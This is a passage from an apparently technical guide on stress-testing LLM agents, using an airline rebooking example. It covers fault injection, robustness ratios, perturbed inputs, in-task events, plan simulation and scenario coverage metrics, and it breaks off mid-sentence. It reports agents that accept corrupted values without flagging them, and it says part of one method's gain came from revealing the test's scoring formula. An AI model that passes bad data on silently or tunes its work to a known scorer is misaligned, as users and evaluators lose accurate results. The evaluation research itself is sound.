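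Tuncali and colleagues could run 200 simulations per trial on a street scene with about 31 billion possible settings, even after they reduced each position and speed to four values. With the same budget, a method that tried combinations systematically and then used the score to choose further settings came closer than random sampling to the borderline collisions they wanted. Random sampling alone would have given them a more favourable picture of the same car. A report that a search found no failures should therefore give the method, the number of rollouts, the model that played the user and the rules on what the user could do.

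It should also say what the search held fixed. StressSim, TIPER and DIVERT vary what the user says but not the environment. No matter how long they ran on the rebooking, they would never test what the agent does when another customer takes the last seat while the traveller is still deciding.

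## Changing environments: faults, altered tools and events during a task

The environment can make the rebooking fail as easily as the traveller can. The seat search may time out, the fare may be wrong, or another customer may buy the last seat. Testers need to distinguish four kinds of change, because the right response to one is often wrong for another.

| Change | In the rebooking | What a sound plan does |
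|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | The seat search times out | Retries after a pause; if the search keeps failing, uses another tool or tells the traveller |
| An interface changes but its meaning doesn't | The departure time arrives as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00" | Adapts and carries on |
| Information is wrong or missing | The search returns an outdated seat count | Checks another source before acting |
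| The world changes | Another customer buys the last seat | Replans, or stops and keeps the old ticket |

An agent that always retries will cope with brief timeouts, but retrying won't help if somebody else has bought the seat. Stopping at anything unusual will keep an agent from acting on a wrong fare, but will also make it give up when a date has a new format.

### Injecting faults into tools

To test how an agent handles faults, testers put a program called a fault injector between the agent and its tools. It passes most calls through and answers the rest with an error or an altered result. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses an injector that intercepts the first call to a chosen tool, and a setting determines whether later calls fail too.

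*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks that classifies tool failures in two ways. An explicit failure returns an error message, while an implicit one returns a well-formed but wrong answer, such as a negative stock count. A transient failure affects only the first call, while a permanent one lasts for the whole run. The agent should retry after a transient failure. After a permanent one, it should switch to an equivalent tool, or stop if none exists.

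The researchers ran each model with a standard prompt and with one that warned about failures. The table gives success rates for two of the nine models.

| Model and prompt | No fault | Error, once | Error, permanent | Wrong answer, once | Wrong answer, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
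| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

Wrong answers hurt performance far more than errors did, even when a second call would have returned the right answer. The warning helped these two models a great deal, although the abstract describes replanning as a problem that prompting doesn't address. Sonnet 4.6 recovered from almost all one-off errors once told to expect them, so it already had the ability to retry. Other models gained less, and MiniMax-M2.7 handled one-off wrong answers no better with the warning than without it.

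The software around the agent can also warn it about faulty results. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a system that attaches a notice to a faulty result, naming the problem and the tools that could help. Across four models, the notice raised the success rate on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1%.

A test in which tools return wrong answers is fair only if the agent can detect them. A negative stock count is suspicious in itself, but the agent can detect a plausible wrong fare only if the scenario includes a second source that contradicts it.

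### The reliability surface

*ReliabilityBench* varies the user's wording and the tools' faults together, and repeats each run. Its *perturbation level*, ε, measures how much the testers have reworded the task, as the sum of the weights assigned to the types of rewording they applied. At 0.1, the testers use synonyms, new date formats and a different order. At 0.2, they add irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through. The correct final state must stay the same however the task is worded, so "tomorrow" and the actual date must lead to the same booking.

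The *fault intensity*, λ, sets the share of tool calls that go wrong, which is 17.5% at λ = 0.2. Half of these faults are timeouts or temporary refusals because of too many requests, and the rest are truncated answers, changed formats and outdated data. At this setting, a plan with five tool calls has a 62% chance of hitting at least one fault (1 − 0.825^5), so the same λ makes the test harder for longer plans.

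The *reliability surface* gives pass^k at each combination of the two settings, averaged over tasks:

$$R(k,\varepsilon,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\text{pass}^{k} \mid \text{rewording at level } \varepsilon,\ \text{faults at intensity } \lambda\right]$$

The experiments covered only a small part of this surface, with two rollouts per task, three levels of rewording, and λ at 0 or 0.2. They tested two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at ε = 0.2, and to 84.0% when faults were added. The size of the combined loss is uncertain, because the paper gives 96.9% both for rollouts without faults and for the average over rollouts with and without them.

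The paper concludes that rate limits, which are refusals after too many requests, are the most harmful fault. Agents succeeded 93.75% of the time when rate limits were the only fault and 96.25% of the time with a mixture of faults. With 80 rollouts in each case, that is a difference between five failures and three. The paper also concludes that a simple agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, copes better than one that also reflects on its failures. The simple agent lost 7.5 points and the reflective one lost 10, but these losses appear under rewording in a table and under faults in a chart.

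The test also misses timeouts that occur after the tool has run. When the injector returns a timeout, the tool hasn't run, so retrying is always harmless. A real booking system may complete a booking and then fail to send the confirmation, and a retry would then buy a second seat. To catch this mistake, the injector has to run the tool and then return an error. A sound agent would look up the traveller's bookings before trying again.

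### Robustness ratios and weak baselines

Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate under altered conditions by its ordinary success rate, and cap the result at 1:

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\ 1\right)$$

An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks normally and 60% with faults has a fault robustness of 0.75, the ratio of the second rate to the first. The environment ratio uses the same formula after format changes, such as "flight_number" becoming "flightNumber". The prompt ratio uses reworded instructions with typos and abbreviations.

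The researchers tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on Princeton's cleaned set of 26 airline tasks and on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files. Overall reliability is the average of robustness, consistency between runs and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence. It rose less than accuracy did, with a moderate gain on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA.

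Most models scored close to 1 on the fault and environment ratios, while the prompt ratio varied widely. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but do worse when prompts are reworded. The design of the fault test probably explains part of this. In the published pseudocode, the injector selects 20% of calls for a fault, then retries each one itself up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A fault reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. In a rollout with ten calls, the agent has only a 19% chance of seeing any fault, so a high fault ratio is weak evidence of how well it recovers.

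A weak baseline can also make an agent look robust. Suppose half the tasks in a test suite are short, with two tool calls each, and half are long, with twelve. Without faults, a strong agent completes all of them and a weak agent completes only the short ones. Then suppose each call has a 5% chance of a fault from which neither agent can recover. A short task avoids a fault with probability 0.95^2, or about 0.90, and a long one with probability 0.95^12, or about 0.54.

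| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success without faults | 50% | 100% |
| Success with faults | 45% | 72% |
| Fault robustness | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The two agents handle faults equally badly. The weak one gets the better ratio because it was already failing the long tasks, where faults are most likely. On the short tasks alone, both have a ratio of 0.90. Testers should therefore compare agents on tasks that both can normally complete.

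### Wrong, missing and irrelevant information

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) altered four inputs that agents read before and during a task: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work, and the descriptions of the tools. For each input, a language model removed something necessary, added something irrelevant, or introduced an error, making twelve kinds of alteration. A second model checked that the goal was unchanged and that the task could still be solved. If an alteration removed a fact the agent needed, a simulated user would supply it on request.

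Ten models each attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers work across software applications. Every model scored lower on both benchmarks when the inputs were altered. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%.

Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative loss on APEX-Agents, 2.5%, but also the lowest score with unaltered inputs. Its score fell from 40.0 to 39.0, while GPT-5.6-Sol's fell from 85.5 to 80.6. Low baselines make the relative losses on Toolathlon imprecise. GLM-5.2 had the largest loss, 55.6%, but its baseline of 16.0 represents four successes in 25 single runs. With three baseline successes, its loss would have been 41%.

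For five models, results on both benchmarks are reported separately for each kind of alteration. On APEX-Agents, changes to the written procedures hurt performance most, with wrong procedures doing slightly more harm than several other alterations. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request hurt far more than any other alteration. An agent could recover by asking the user for the missing information, so the loss largely measures how often agents fail to ask.

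Changing a tool's description can do more harm than removing the tool. With Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a description lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. Each figure comes from 19 altered tasks, so the difference is only about three tasks. Xu and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a missing tool is easy to notice, while a tool with a false description still runs without an error.

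The researchers also read 30 failed runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks that it had completed with unaltered inputs. In 27 of them, the agent never wrote that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt, and in one, it clearly stated a problem but then gave up without asking the user. The agent never expressed suspicion in any of the 30 runs that the instructions, context or tools had been altered. In 13 runs, its first error was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps.

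These counts don't measure how often agents question bad inputs in general. The sample includes only failures, so it omits any run in which the agent noticed the problem and recovered. It also covers only one model, chosen because it had the largest loss on APEX-Agents.

In one APEX-Agents failure, the agent could have found a missing number by checking a slide deck it had access to. The task was to calculate how much value an acquisition would add, which depends on the difference between two valuation multiples. The researchers had deleted the buyer's multiple, 17.1, from the notes carried over from an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in the deck. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure named in its notes. It then multiplied the earnings by the other multiple and reported 2,097 instead of 5,871.6.

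### Events during a task

A tester can alter inputs before the agent starts, but some events, such as the sale of the last seat, have to happen while it is working. *Gaia2* (2026) handles these with an event queue, which holds actions by the agent, the user and the environment in order of time. An event can occur at a set time or after another event, so a tester could schedule the sale for minute five or for the moment after the agent finds the seat.

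*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) instead changes the environment between tasks, just before selected ones. The agent is not told and has to discover each change through its tools, which tests whether it still relies on what it learned earlier.

Changes during a task can be hard for agents even when the goal is simple. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), five models had to collect keys and find an exit on a grid. Hazards spread, the player sometimes jumped to another square, and moves became less reliable over time. On the smallest grid, the best model won 50% of its games. The ranking changed with grid size, but each model played only 50 games per size, and the top three on the smallest grid were one win apart. The main experiment also hid part of the map and added errors to what the agent saw, so the low scores don't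 measure the effect of changes alone.

A customer adds a further complication, because people react to what the agent tells them. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a simulator for testing customer-service agents at Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. Its simulated customers start with a goal, some knowledge, and a set of possible reactions. A reaction becomes available only when the customer has seen the signal attached to it:

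$$K_t = k_0 \cup \{r_\ell : \sigma_\ell \text{ has appeared in the customer's history by turn } t\}$$

Here k₀ is what the customer knows at the start, r is a reaction, σ is its signal, and K is what the customer can use at turn t.

In one case, a customer's order hasn't arrived although the company's records list it as delivered. The case unfolds in four steps:

1. The customer reports that the order is missing. The customer doesn't know what the records contain.
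2. The agent looks up the order, and the simulator returns "delivered".
3. The agent tells the customer. This unlocks the next reaction, and the customer replies that nothing came.
4. The agent has to handle the disputed delivery under the company's current rules.

If the agent answers without looking up the order, the customer never learns about the record and the dispute doesn't arise. The simulator then scores the run on what the agent did and marks the dispute as untested. Withholding the record until the agent looks up the order also keeps the customer from revealing it early.

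Business events can also make new customer reactions possible. The simulator moves its virtual clock forward when the conversation has to wait, for example for a refund review. When the review finishes, the customer may see the result and respond. The records can change only when the simulator carries out an action or a scheduled event occurs. To pass, the agent must take the required steps, do nothing the rules forbid, and leave the records in the right final state.

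Jiang and colleagues used 559 such cases to compare successive versions of their own model before giving them to customers. The version with the highest simulated success rate, 95.3%, had a customer satisfaction rate 3.1 percentage points below that of GPT-5.4, which served other customers at the same time. The latest version scored lower in simulation, at 94.1%, but its satisfaction rate was 1.7 points above GPT-5.4's, a difference that could be due to chance. Simulated success therefore didn't predict which version customers would prefer. Satisfaction also depends on things the success rate doesn't measure, such as tone, and few customers left ratings. The researchers haven't yet measured how closely the simulator matches real service.

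### Changing the traveller and the flight together

In the rebooking scenario, some failures appear only when both the traveller and the environment differ from the ordinary case. Suppose the agent finds one seat on the later flight at minute one and quotes the price. When the traveller agrees, the agent cancels the old ticket and then tries to book the seat. The testers vary how quickly the traveller decides and whether another customer takes the seat at minute five. The traveller is left without a ticket only if they agree after minute five and the other customer has taken the seat.

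| | Seat stays available | Another customer wants the seat at minute five |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller agrees at minute two | Rebooked | Rebooked before minute five |
| Traveller agrees at minute eight | Rebooked | Old ticket cancelled, no new flight |

A tester who changes one thing at a time runs only the three combinations that succeed. The agent fails when the traveller is slow to decide and the other customer takes the seat in the meantime, because its plan relies on a search result that is by then seven minutes old.

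Searching again just before cancelling would catch this case, although the seat could still disappear between the search and the booking. Booking the new flight first removes that risk but creates another. The traveller bought the old ticket eighteen hours ago, and the agent can cancel it for a refund only within the next six hours. A traveller who takes seven hours to decide would have to pay for two tickets, unless the agent checks the time limit again before booking. To test this, the simulator needs a clock that advances while the traveller decides.

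How testers trigger the sale affects what they measure. If it always happens at minute five, a fast agent may finish before it, so the result depends partly on speed. Triggering the sale as soon as the agent has quoted the seat gives every agent that gets that far the same problem, so the test measures how each one responds. Testers who use a fixed time should report how many rollouts had the sale occur before the agent cancelled, since the others don't show how the agent would have coped.

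The outcome check has to change with the event. Once the later flight is full, the agent should keep the existing booking or book another flight that the traveller accepts. Under the original answer key, an agent that kept the booking would fail. *DynaWeave* (2026), a method for adding events to existing tasks, therefore generates the events and the rules for checking the result together.

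## Simulating a plan before carrying it out

An agent can also use simulation in the middle of a task. Before cancelling anything, the airline's agent could try its plan on a copy of the booking system in which the last seat disappears. If the traveller ends up without a ticket, the agent can choose another plan. This simulation tests a fixed plan, whereas the tests described so far let the agent change its plan when something went wrong.

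### Fixed plans and agents that can revise

*DynaDrive-Bench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this difference matters for agents that manage a person's day of driving, including when to leave, where to park and whether to refuel. The researchers simulated 144 difficult days in twelve cities. To complete a day, the driver had to finish every errand and get home with enough fuel or charge for the next morning.

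Plans calculated from the forecast completed all 144 days when run on that forecast. They completed 78.5% when run on the simulated days, which included crashes and full car parks that the forecast had missed. These plans changed only if the driver changed the request. A rule-based planner that kept updating its plan with live information completed 86.8%.

An agent can revise its plan only if it notices that something has gone wrong. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) had six language models write plans for 100 cooking tasks, then ran each plan step by step through a simulated kitchen. An *immediate failure*, such as trying to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge, blocks a step. A *latent failure*, such as cutting salad vegetables on the board just used for raw chicken, causes no error.

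The best model wrote only 17 plans out of 100 with no immediate or latent failure. That figure understates how well an agent that can revise its plan would do, because most of the failures were immediate and the agent would see the error. But depending on the model, 29% to 56% of plans contained a latent failure, and many of those were irreversible. Cancelling a ticket before looking for a seat is a similar mistake, because the cancellation succeeds and the agent sees no error.

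### Choosing among simulated plans

To test a plan, the agent or tester simulates it several times from the current situation, each time combining a way the user might behave with conditions that might arise. The conditions can come from real records. For example, *PlanU*, a 2025 planning method, was tested on itineraries in which about 19% of flights and 2% of trains ran late, and a delay could make later steps impossible.

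Each run records whether the plan reached the goal, what resources it used and where it went wrong. In *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated society of language-model agents, the simulator returns the first step that breaks a rule. The agent tries to repair that step, perhaps by adding a meal before work, and makes a new plan only if small repairs fail.

Suppose forecast j has probability w_j, and plan p costs c(p, j) in it. F(p, j) is 1 if the plan fails and 0 otherwise. Three common rules for choosing a plan are:

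- *Average result:* choose the plan with the lowest mean cost, Σ w_j c(p, j).
- *Worst result:* choose the plan whose highest cost in any forecast is lowest.
- *Failure limit:* rule out plans whose failure probability, Σ w_j F(p, j), is above a limit δ, then choose the cheapest of the rest on average.

The failure limit dates back at least to *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning* (Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld, 1994), which required a plan's probability of success to meet a threshold instead of requiring proof that the plan would reach its goal.

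These rules can lead to different choices even between two simple plans. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) describes an agent choosing between a flight with a tight connection and a later one that costs $50 more but allows more time. Suppose the rebooking agent has a similar choice. The first flight is late 10% of the time, and 20% of travellers need extra time to change planes. The traveller misses the tight connection only if both happen, and then has to pay for a hotel and a new ticket. The numbers below are invented.

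| Forecast | Probability | Short connection | Long connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight on time, traveller changes planes quickly | 0.72 | $100 | $150 |
| Flight on time, traveller needs extra time | 0.18 | $100 | $150 |
| Flight late, traveller changes planes quickly | 0.08 | $100 | $150 |
| Flight late, traveller needs extra time | 0.02 | $900 | $150 |
| **Mean cost** | | $116 | $150 |
| **Worst cost** | | $900 | $150 |
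| **Failure probability** | | 2% | 0% |

The short connection does better on average, but its worst result is worse than the long connection's. Both plans meet a failure limit of 5%, and the agent picks the short connection because it is cheaper. A limit of 1% rules out the short connection.

The best plan also depends on the traveller. For someone who needs extra time, the short connection fails 10% of the time and costs $180 on average, so the long connection is better even by average cost. An agent that asked, before choosing a connection, whether the traveller needs extra time would lower the mean cost over all travellers to $110.

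Each rule has a practical weakness. The average and the failure limit need probabilities, and *An Eco-Friendly Tourism Trip Planner Driven by Z-Number Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a handful of observations are too few to estimate them reliably. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If the agent drew 50 forecasts at random, it would have a 36% chance of never seeing the short connection fail.

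Comparing plans by their worst result makes the choice depend on which forecasts the tester includes. If the tester adds a storm that strands the traveller at the same cost on either route, both plans have the same worst result, and the comparison no longer favours either one. For public transport, *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (2015) concludes that requiring a journey to succeed in every delay scenario is too conservative in practice.

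He and Lim would show the traveller the simulated outcomes and let them decide. That makes sense when the choice depends on how much risk the traveller will accept. However, their paper is a proposal and doesn't test whether people choose better this way.

### Accepting a lower average for less variation

A planner can also trade some of the average for a more predictable result. Pimentel and Brem (1994), in *Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments*, a conference paper posted online in 2013, did this with a *robustness factor* R. They scaled the value V of each possible final state to lie between 0 and 1, then had the planner maximise the expected value of

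$$U_R(V) = V^{\,1-R}, \qquad 0 \le R < 1$$

At R = 0, the planner maximises the ordinary average. As R rises, it gives more weight to avoiding very low values than to reaching very high ones. At R = 0.5, for example, a guaranteed value of 0.36 has a utility of 0.6. An even chance of 0 or 0.8 has a higher mean value, 0.4, but a utility of only 0.45, so the planner chooses the guaranteed value.

Pimentel and Brem tested this on a simulated robot arm that stacks five blocks, worth one to five points each. A block scores its worth multiplied by its height in the stack. Most actions succeed 72% of the time, and each plan specifies what to do after a success or a failure. They simulated one plan for R = 0.5 and one for R = 0.6, 10,000 times each.

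| | R = 0.5 | R = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 32.06 | 31.50 |
| Standard deviation | 9.67 | 6.82 |
| Best possible score | 51 | 43 |

The plan for R = 0.5 first builds a taller base out of a low-value block, so that the two most valuable blocks can go on top. It scores 51 if all six actions succeed, but only 13 if it gets no further than the third. The plan for R = 0.6 moves the most valuable block first, which takes two successful actions and secures at least 23 points. Its mean score is less than 2% lower than the first plan's, and its standard deviation is 29% lower.

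In those 10,000 runs, actions succeeded exactly as often as the planner had assumed, so the result shows that the robustness factor works when the forecast is right.

### SimAct: simulation before every new course of action

Hu and colleagues added simulation to their driving agents with a method called SimAct. It works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes up to four plans for the rest of the day.
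2. The simulator copies the current situation into a forecast city, which contains typical traffic, expected queues and any incidents the agent already knows about.
3. It runs each plan to the end of the day and reports lateness, waiting, spending, remaining energy and any problems.
4. It recommends the cheapest plan that completes the day. The agent can follow this advice or ignore it.

The agent must simulate a plan before its first action and again whenever events depart from the plan. It also can't easily give up while any of its simulated plans still completes the day.

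The requirement to simulate addresses some agents' tendency to ignore an optional simulator. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, offered agents a simulator for games, robot tasks and questions about images. Some agents used it in fewer than 1% of cases. Requiring them to use it didn't reliably improve performance, because agents often misread the results or failed to act on them. SimAct makes the results easier to use by comparing whole plans and naming the best one.

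Hu and colleagues scored each day from 0 to 100, with 0 for an incomplete day. They compared the cost of each completed day, counting money, time and lateness, with that of a reference plan made with full knowledge of the day. A completed day scored 100 if its cost was no higher than the plan's, and the score halved for every 10% of extra cost. SimAct raised the average score across eight agents from 34.6 to 48.2, and each agent improved by 7.9 to 24.2 points. Incomplete days fell from 155 to 70 out of 1,152, mostly because fewer drivers got home without enough energy for the next morning.

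Part of this gain came from telling the agents how the test was scored. SimAct ranks plans with the cost formula used for scoring, which the agents otherwise never see. When the researchers tested three agents with a version that ranked plans without the formula's weights, the average gain fell from 12.7 points to 6.9, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's gain fell from 7.9 to 0.7. SimAct also allowed longer replies than the ordinary runs did.

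DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score dropped from 29.6 to 24.1 when it had to predict the results of its plans without the simulator. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, found something similar in a text-based household game. Three models were 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to choose the best action when they saw the true result of each possible action, while results the models imagined made almost no difference. Over whole games, however, imagining results raised one model's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%. A reminder of what the agent had already seen produced two-thirds of that gain.

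SimAct's forecast can't include road closures nobody has announced, car parks that suddenly fill up, or requests the driver hasn't made yet. SimAct also produces only one version of the day, so the agent can't calculate a failure probability or compare worst-case results. A plan that leaves one minute to spare before an appointment looks as punctual as one that leaves twenty.

With SimAct, six of the eight agents arrived on time for fewer appointments. GPT-6 Sol's on-time rate fell from 93% to 75%. The reference plans, which were made with full knowledge of each day, were on time for only 66% of appointments because the cost formula allows some lateness in exchange for less waiting. The agents' lower rates therefore don't necessarily come from poor forecasts.

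Forcing the agents to follow the recommendation lowered GPT-6 Sol's score to 40.6, below the 50.7 it scored without simulation. The researchers found that the model was better than the forecast at judging departure times.

### Revising a plan as constraints appear

An agent may also have to revise a plan because it didn't know all the requirements. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian et al., 2026) tests this with 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. Each task has hidden constraints on what is available ("there is no iron at home") and on what the user will accept, such as no tools that produce high heat. At the middle difficulty level, a task has about 20 constraints on what is available and 22 on what the user will accept.

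The agent proposes a complete plan, and language models check it against the hidden constraints. A simulated user then reveals only the constraints the plan violates, and the agent tries again. The attempt ends when a plan satisfies every constraint, when the agent runs out of turns, or when two plans in a row break only constraints already revealed. To count as a success, the final plan must also be safe, physically plausible and likely to work.

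GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored highest of the ten models tested, at 67.75%. Forgetting constraints was not the main problem for most of the stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro found a plan that satisfied every constraint in 91% of tasks but succeeded in only 35%, because many of those plans wouldn't have done the job well enough. When Liu and colleagues repeated all the known constraints at every turn, accuracy rose by less than three points for three of the four models they tried this on.

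Feedback on a plan's quality raised accuracy by about ten points, but the share of plans that satisfied every constraint fell by roughly 20 points for two proprietary models and 40 for two open-weight ones. The models fixed the fault identified in the feedback but broke requirements they had already met. For example, after a traveller rejects a price, an airline agent might find a cheaper flight on the wrong day. The agent should therefore repeat all the earlier forecasts and checks on each revised plan.

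The benchmark's agents never carry out their plans, so they can safely discover a constraint by violating it. An agent that learned the fare rules by cancelling a real ticket couldn't undo the cancellation by revising its plan.

### When a plan fits the forecast's errors

Simulating more plans can make the final choice worse. A plan may get a high forecast score because it is good or because the forecast overestimates it, and picking the highest-scoring plan favours both. Suppose all the plans are equally good, and the forecast's errors are independent and normally distributed. The forecast will then overestimate the highest-scoring of four plans by about one standard deviation, on average. With 100 plans, it will overestimate the highest-scoring one by about two and a half standard deviations.

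*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect in planners that use a *world model*, a neural network trained to predict the results of actions. One task was to move through a door between two rooms. In each round, the planner tested 300 sequences of actions in the world model and used the 30 with the best predicted results to guide the next round. After every round, the researchers carried out the current plan in the real environment, which in this study was a simulator.

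The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The bad plans' predicted results were about as good as those of the plans that worked, so the predictions were little help in spotting failures.

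Tian and colleagues reduced the problem by checking each plan against its own prediction. A second network estimates the total movement needed to get from one predicted state to the next. The planner then penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that movement. With this check, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%.

SimAct searches far less, considering at most four plans at a time, and its simulator has explicit rules, so it should be less prone to this problem. But Hu and colleagues didn't test whether more candidates would make its choices worse. Even a carefully built simulator carries some risk. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, when an agent can choose from a broad enough range of behaviour, a model that doesn't rank the options exactly as reality does will put at least one pair in the wrong order, unless it rates them all the same. The proof doesn't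 establish how serious that mistake would be.

Small errors grow over a long simulation, so *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends planning in short stages and replanning with real feedback. In the rebooking example, the agent could get that feedback by searching for seats again just before the cancellation. The chosen plan also needs a fresh test on new forecasts, just as a user found by an adversarial search needs a fresh test, but new forecasts won't reveal an error that all the forecasts share.

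Finding a shared error requires results from the actual environment. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a model predicted that a robot arm would pick up a cube even when its grip had missed. The researchers ran the planner's choices in the actual environment and retrained the model on the results, including the failures. With a second model, the same approach raised the success rate on the harder tasks from 66.6% to 84.8%.

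## Measuring how much a scenario suite covers

The size of a scenario suite doesn't show how much it tests, because 300 scenarios may all use versions of the same polite traveller. A coverage measure divides what the suite exercised by everything it could have exercised, so the tester first has to decide what "everything" includes. For automated driving, *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) adopts two requirements from earlier research: the measure must be a percentage, and 100% must be reachable in practice. A count of scenarios or kilometres driven doesn't qualify because it has no upper limit, and neither does a count of failures, because nobody knows the total.

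Testers can measure how well a suite covers the conditions in the scenarios, the agent's behaviour, the range of real users, or the job the agent is meant to do. A suite can score high on one of these and low on another.

### Combinations of conditions

Suppose the airline describes every rebooking scenario by four factors with three values each:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Gives all details at once; gives them when asked; gives them in fragments |
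| Temper | Calm; impatient; angry |
| Permissibility | The airline allows the change; allows it only as a cancellation and a new booking; forbids it |
| Environment | Nothing changes; the seat search times out; the last seat sells during the conversation |

There are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. An airline could run all of these, but with ten such factors there would be 59,049. *Combinatorial testing*, a method from ordinary software, asks for less. The suite only has to include every combination of t values from different factors at least once. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the *t-way coverage* of a suite D as

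$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

where Dᵗ is the set of t-way value combinations that appear in the suite and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones. Impossible combinations don't count towards the total.

For t = 2, the four factors form six pairs, and each pair of factors has nine pairs of values, which makes 54. One scenario contains six value pairs, so a suite needs at least nine scenarios to include them all. These nine are enough:

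| Test | Disclosure | Temper | Permissibility | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All at once | Calm | Allowed | Nothing changes |
| 2 | All at once | Impatient | Cancel and rebook | Search times out |
| 3 | All at once | Angry | Forbidden | Last seat sells |
| 4 | When asked | Calm | Cancel and rebook | Last seat sells |
| 5 | When asked | Impatient | Forbidden | Nothing changes |
| 6 | When asked | Angry | Allowed | Search times out |
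| 7 | In fragments | Calm | Forbidden | Search times out |
| 8 | In fragments | Impatient | Allowed | Last seat sells |
| 9 | In fragments | Angry | Cancel and rebook | Nothing changes |

Every value pair appears in exactly one row. An angry traveller meets a timeout in test 6, for example.

The nine tests leave out 72 of the 81 full combinations and 72 of the 108 three-way combinations. One of the missing three-way combinations could leave a traveller without a ticket. In it, the agent has to cancel before it can rebook, the traveller gives details in fragments, and the last seat sells before the traveller has finished. Only test 4 combines cancelling and rebooking with a sale, and its traveller answers promptly. A suite that includes every three-way combination needs 27 scenarios.

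Testers often settle for covering pairs because of findings from ordinary software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses of fault reports in which two-way testing could detect over 70% of faults and three-way testing about 90%. Another study found that six-way testing could detect nearly all faults. Some agent failures also seem to depend on a combination, such as those Shim and colleagues saw when users were impatient and sent incomplete messages.

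Unlike a conventional program, which usually repeats its mistakes, an agent may fail a test on only some runs, so each test needs several rollouts. When a test fails, the cause could be any of its six value pairs or none of them, so the tester has to change one factor at a time to find it.

Full pairwise coverage also leaves out factors that nobody listed. The nine tests, for example, include no traveller who writes in Spanish or books for two people. The figure also can't distinguish these nine tests from a much larger suite that reaches 100% too. Qin and colleagues describe a measure that can, *tuple density*. It takes the highest t for which a suite covers every combination of t factors' values, then adds the share of combinations it covers for t + 1 factors. The nine tests score 2 + 36/108 = 2.33, and a set of 27 that covers every triple scores 3.33.

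The same counting can compare a suite with actual use. Let R be a sample of real conversations. The *set difference coverage* of Cody and colleagues is then the share of the value combinations in R that the suite D lacks:

$$1 - \frac{|R^t \cap D^t|}{|R^t|}$$

If last month's customers produced 40 of the 54 value pairs and a suite contains 30 of those 40, the result is 1 − 30/40, or 0.25. Lower values are better, unlike with ordinary coverage.

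### What the agent did

Scenarios with different descriptions may still lead the agent to do the same thing every time. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) therefore measures coverage in five ways from the agent's trajectories. This table uses invented figures for an airline agent.

| Measure | What it counts | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Tools the agent called at least once, out of all its tools | 8 of 10 | 0.80 |
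| Path | Distinct sequences of actions and tool calls, out of an estimated total | 30 of 42 | 0.71 |
| State | Distinct situations the agent reached, n, on the curve 1 − e^(−n/λ) | n = 100, λ = 100 | 0.63 |
| Boundary | Extreme values of tool inputs, such as zero bags, that the agent used | 6 of 20 | 0.30 |
| Model | Language models tested, out of those the agent should work with | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |

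The overall score is the geometric mean of the five, which is the fifth root of their product:

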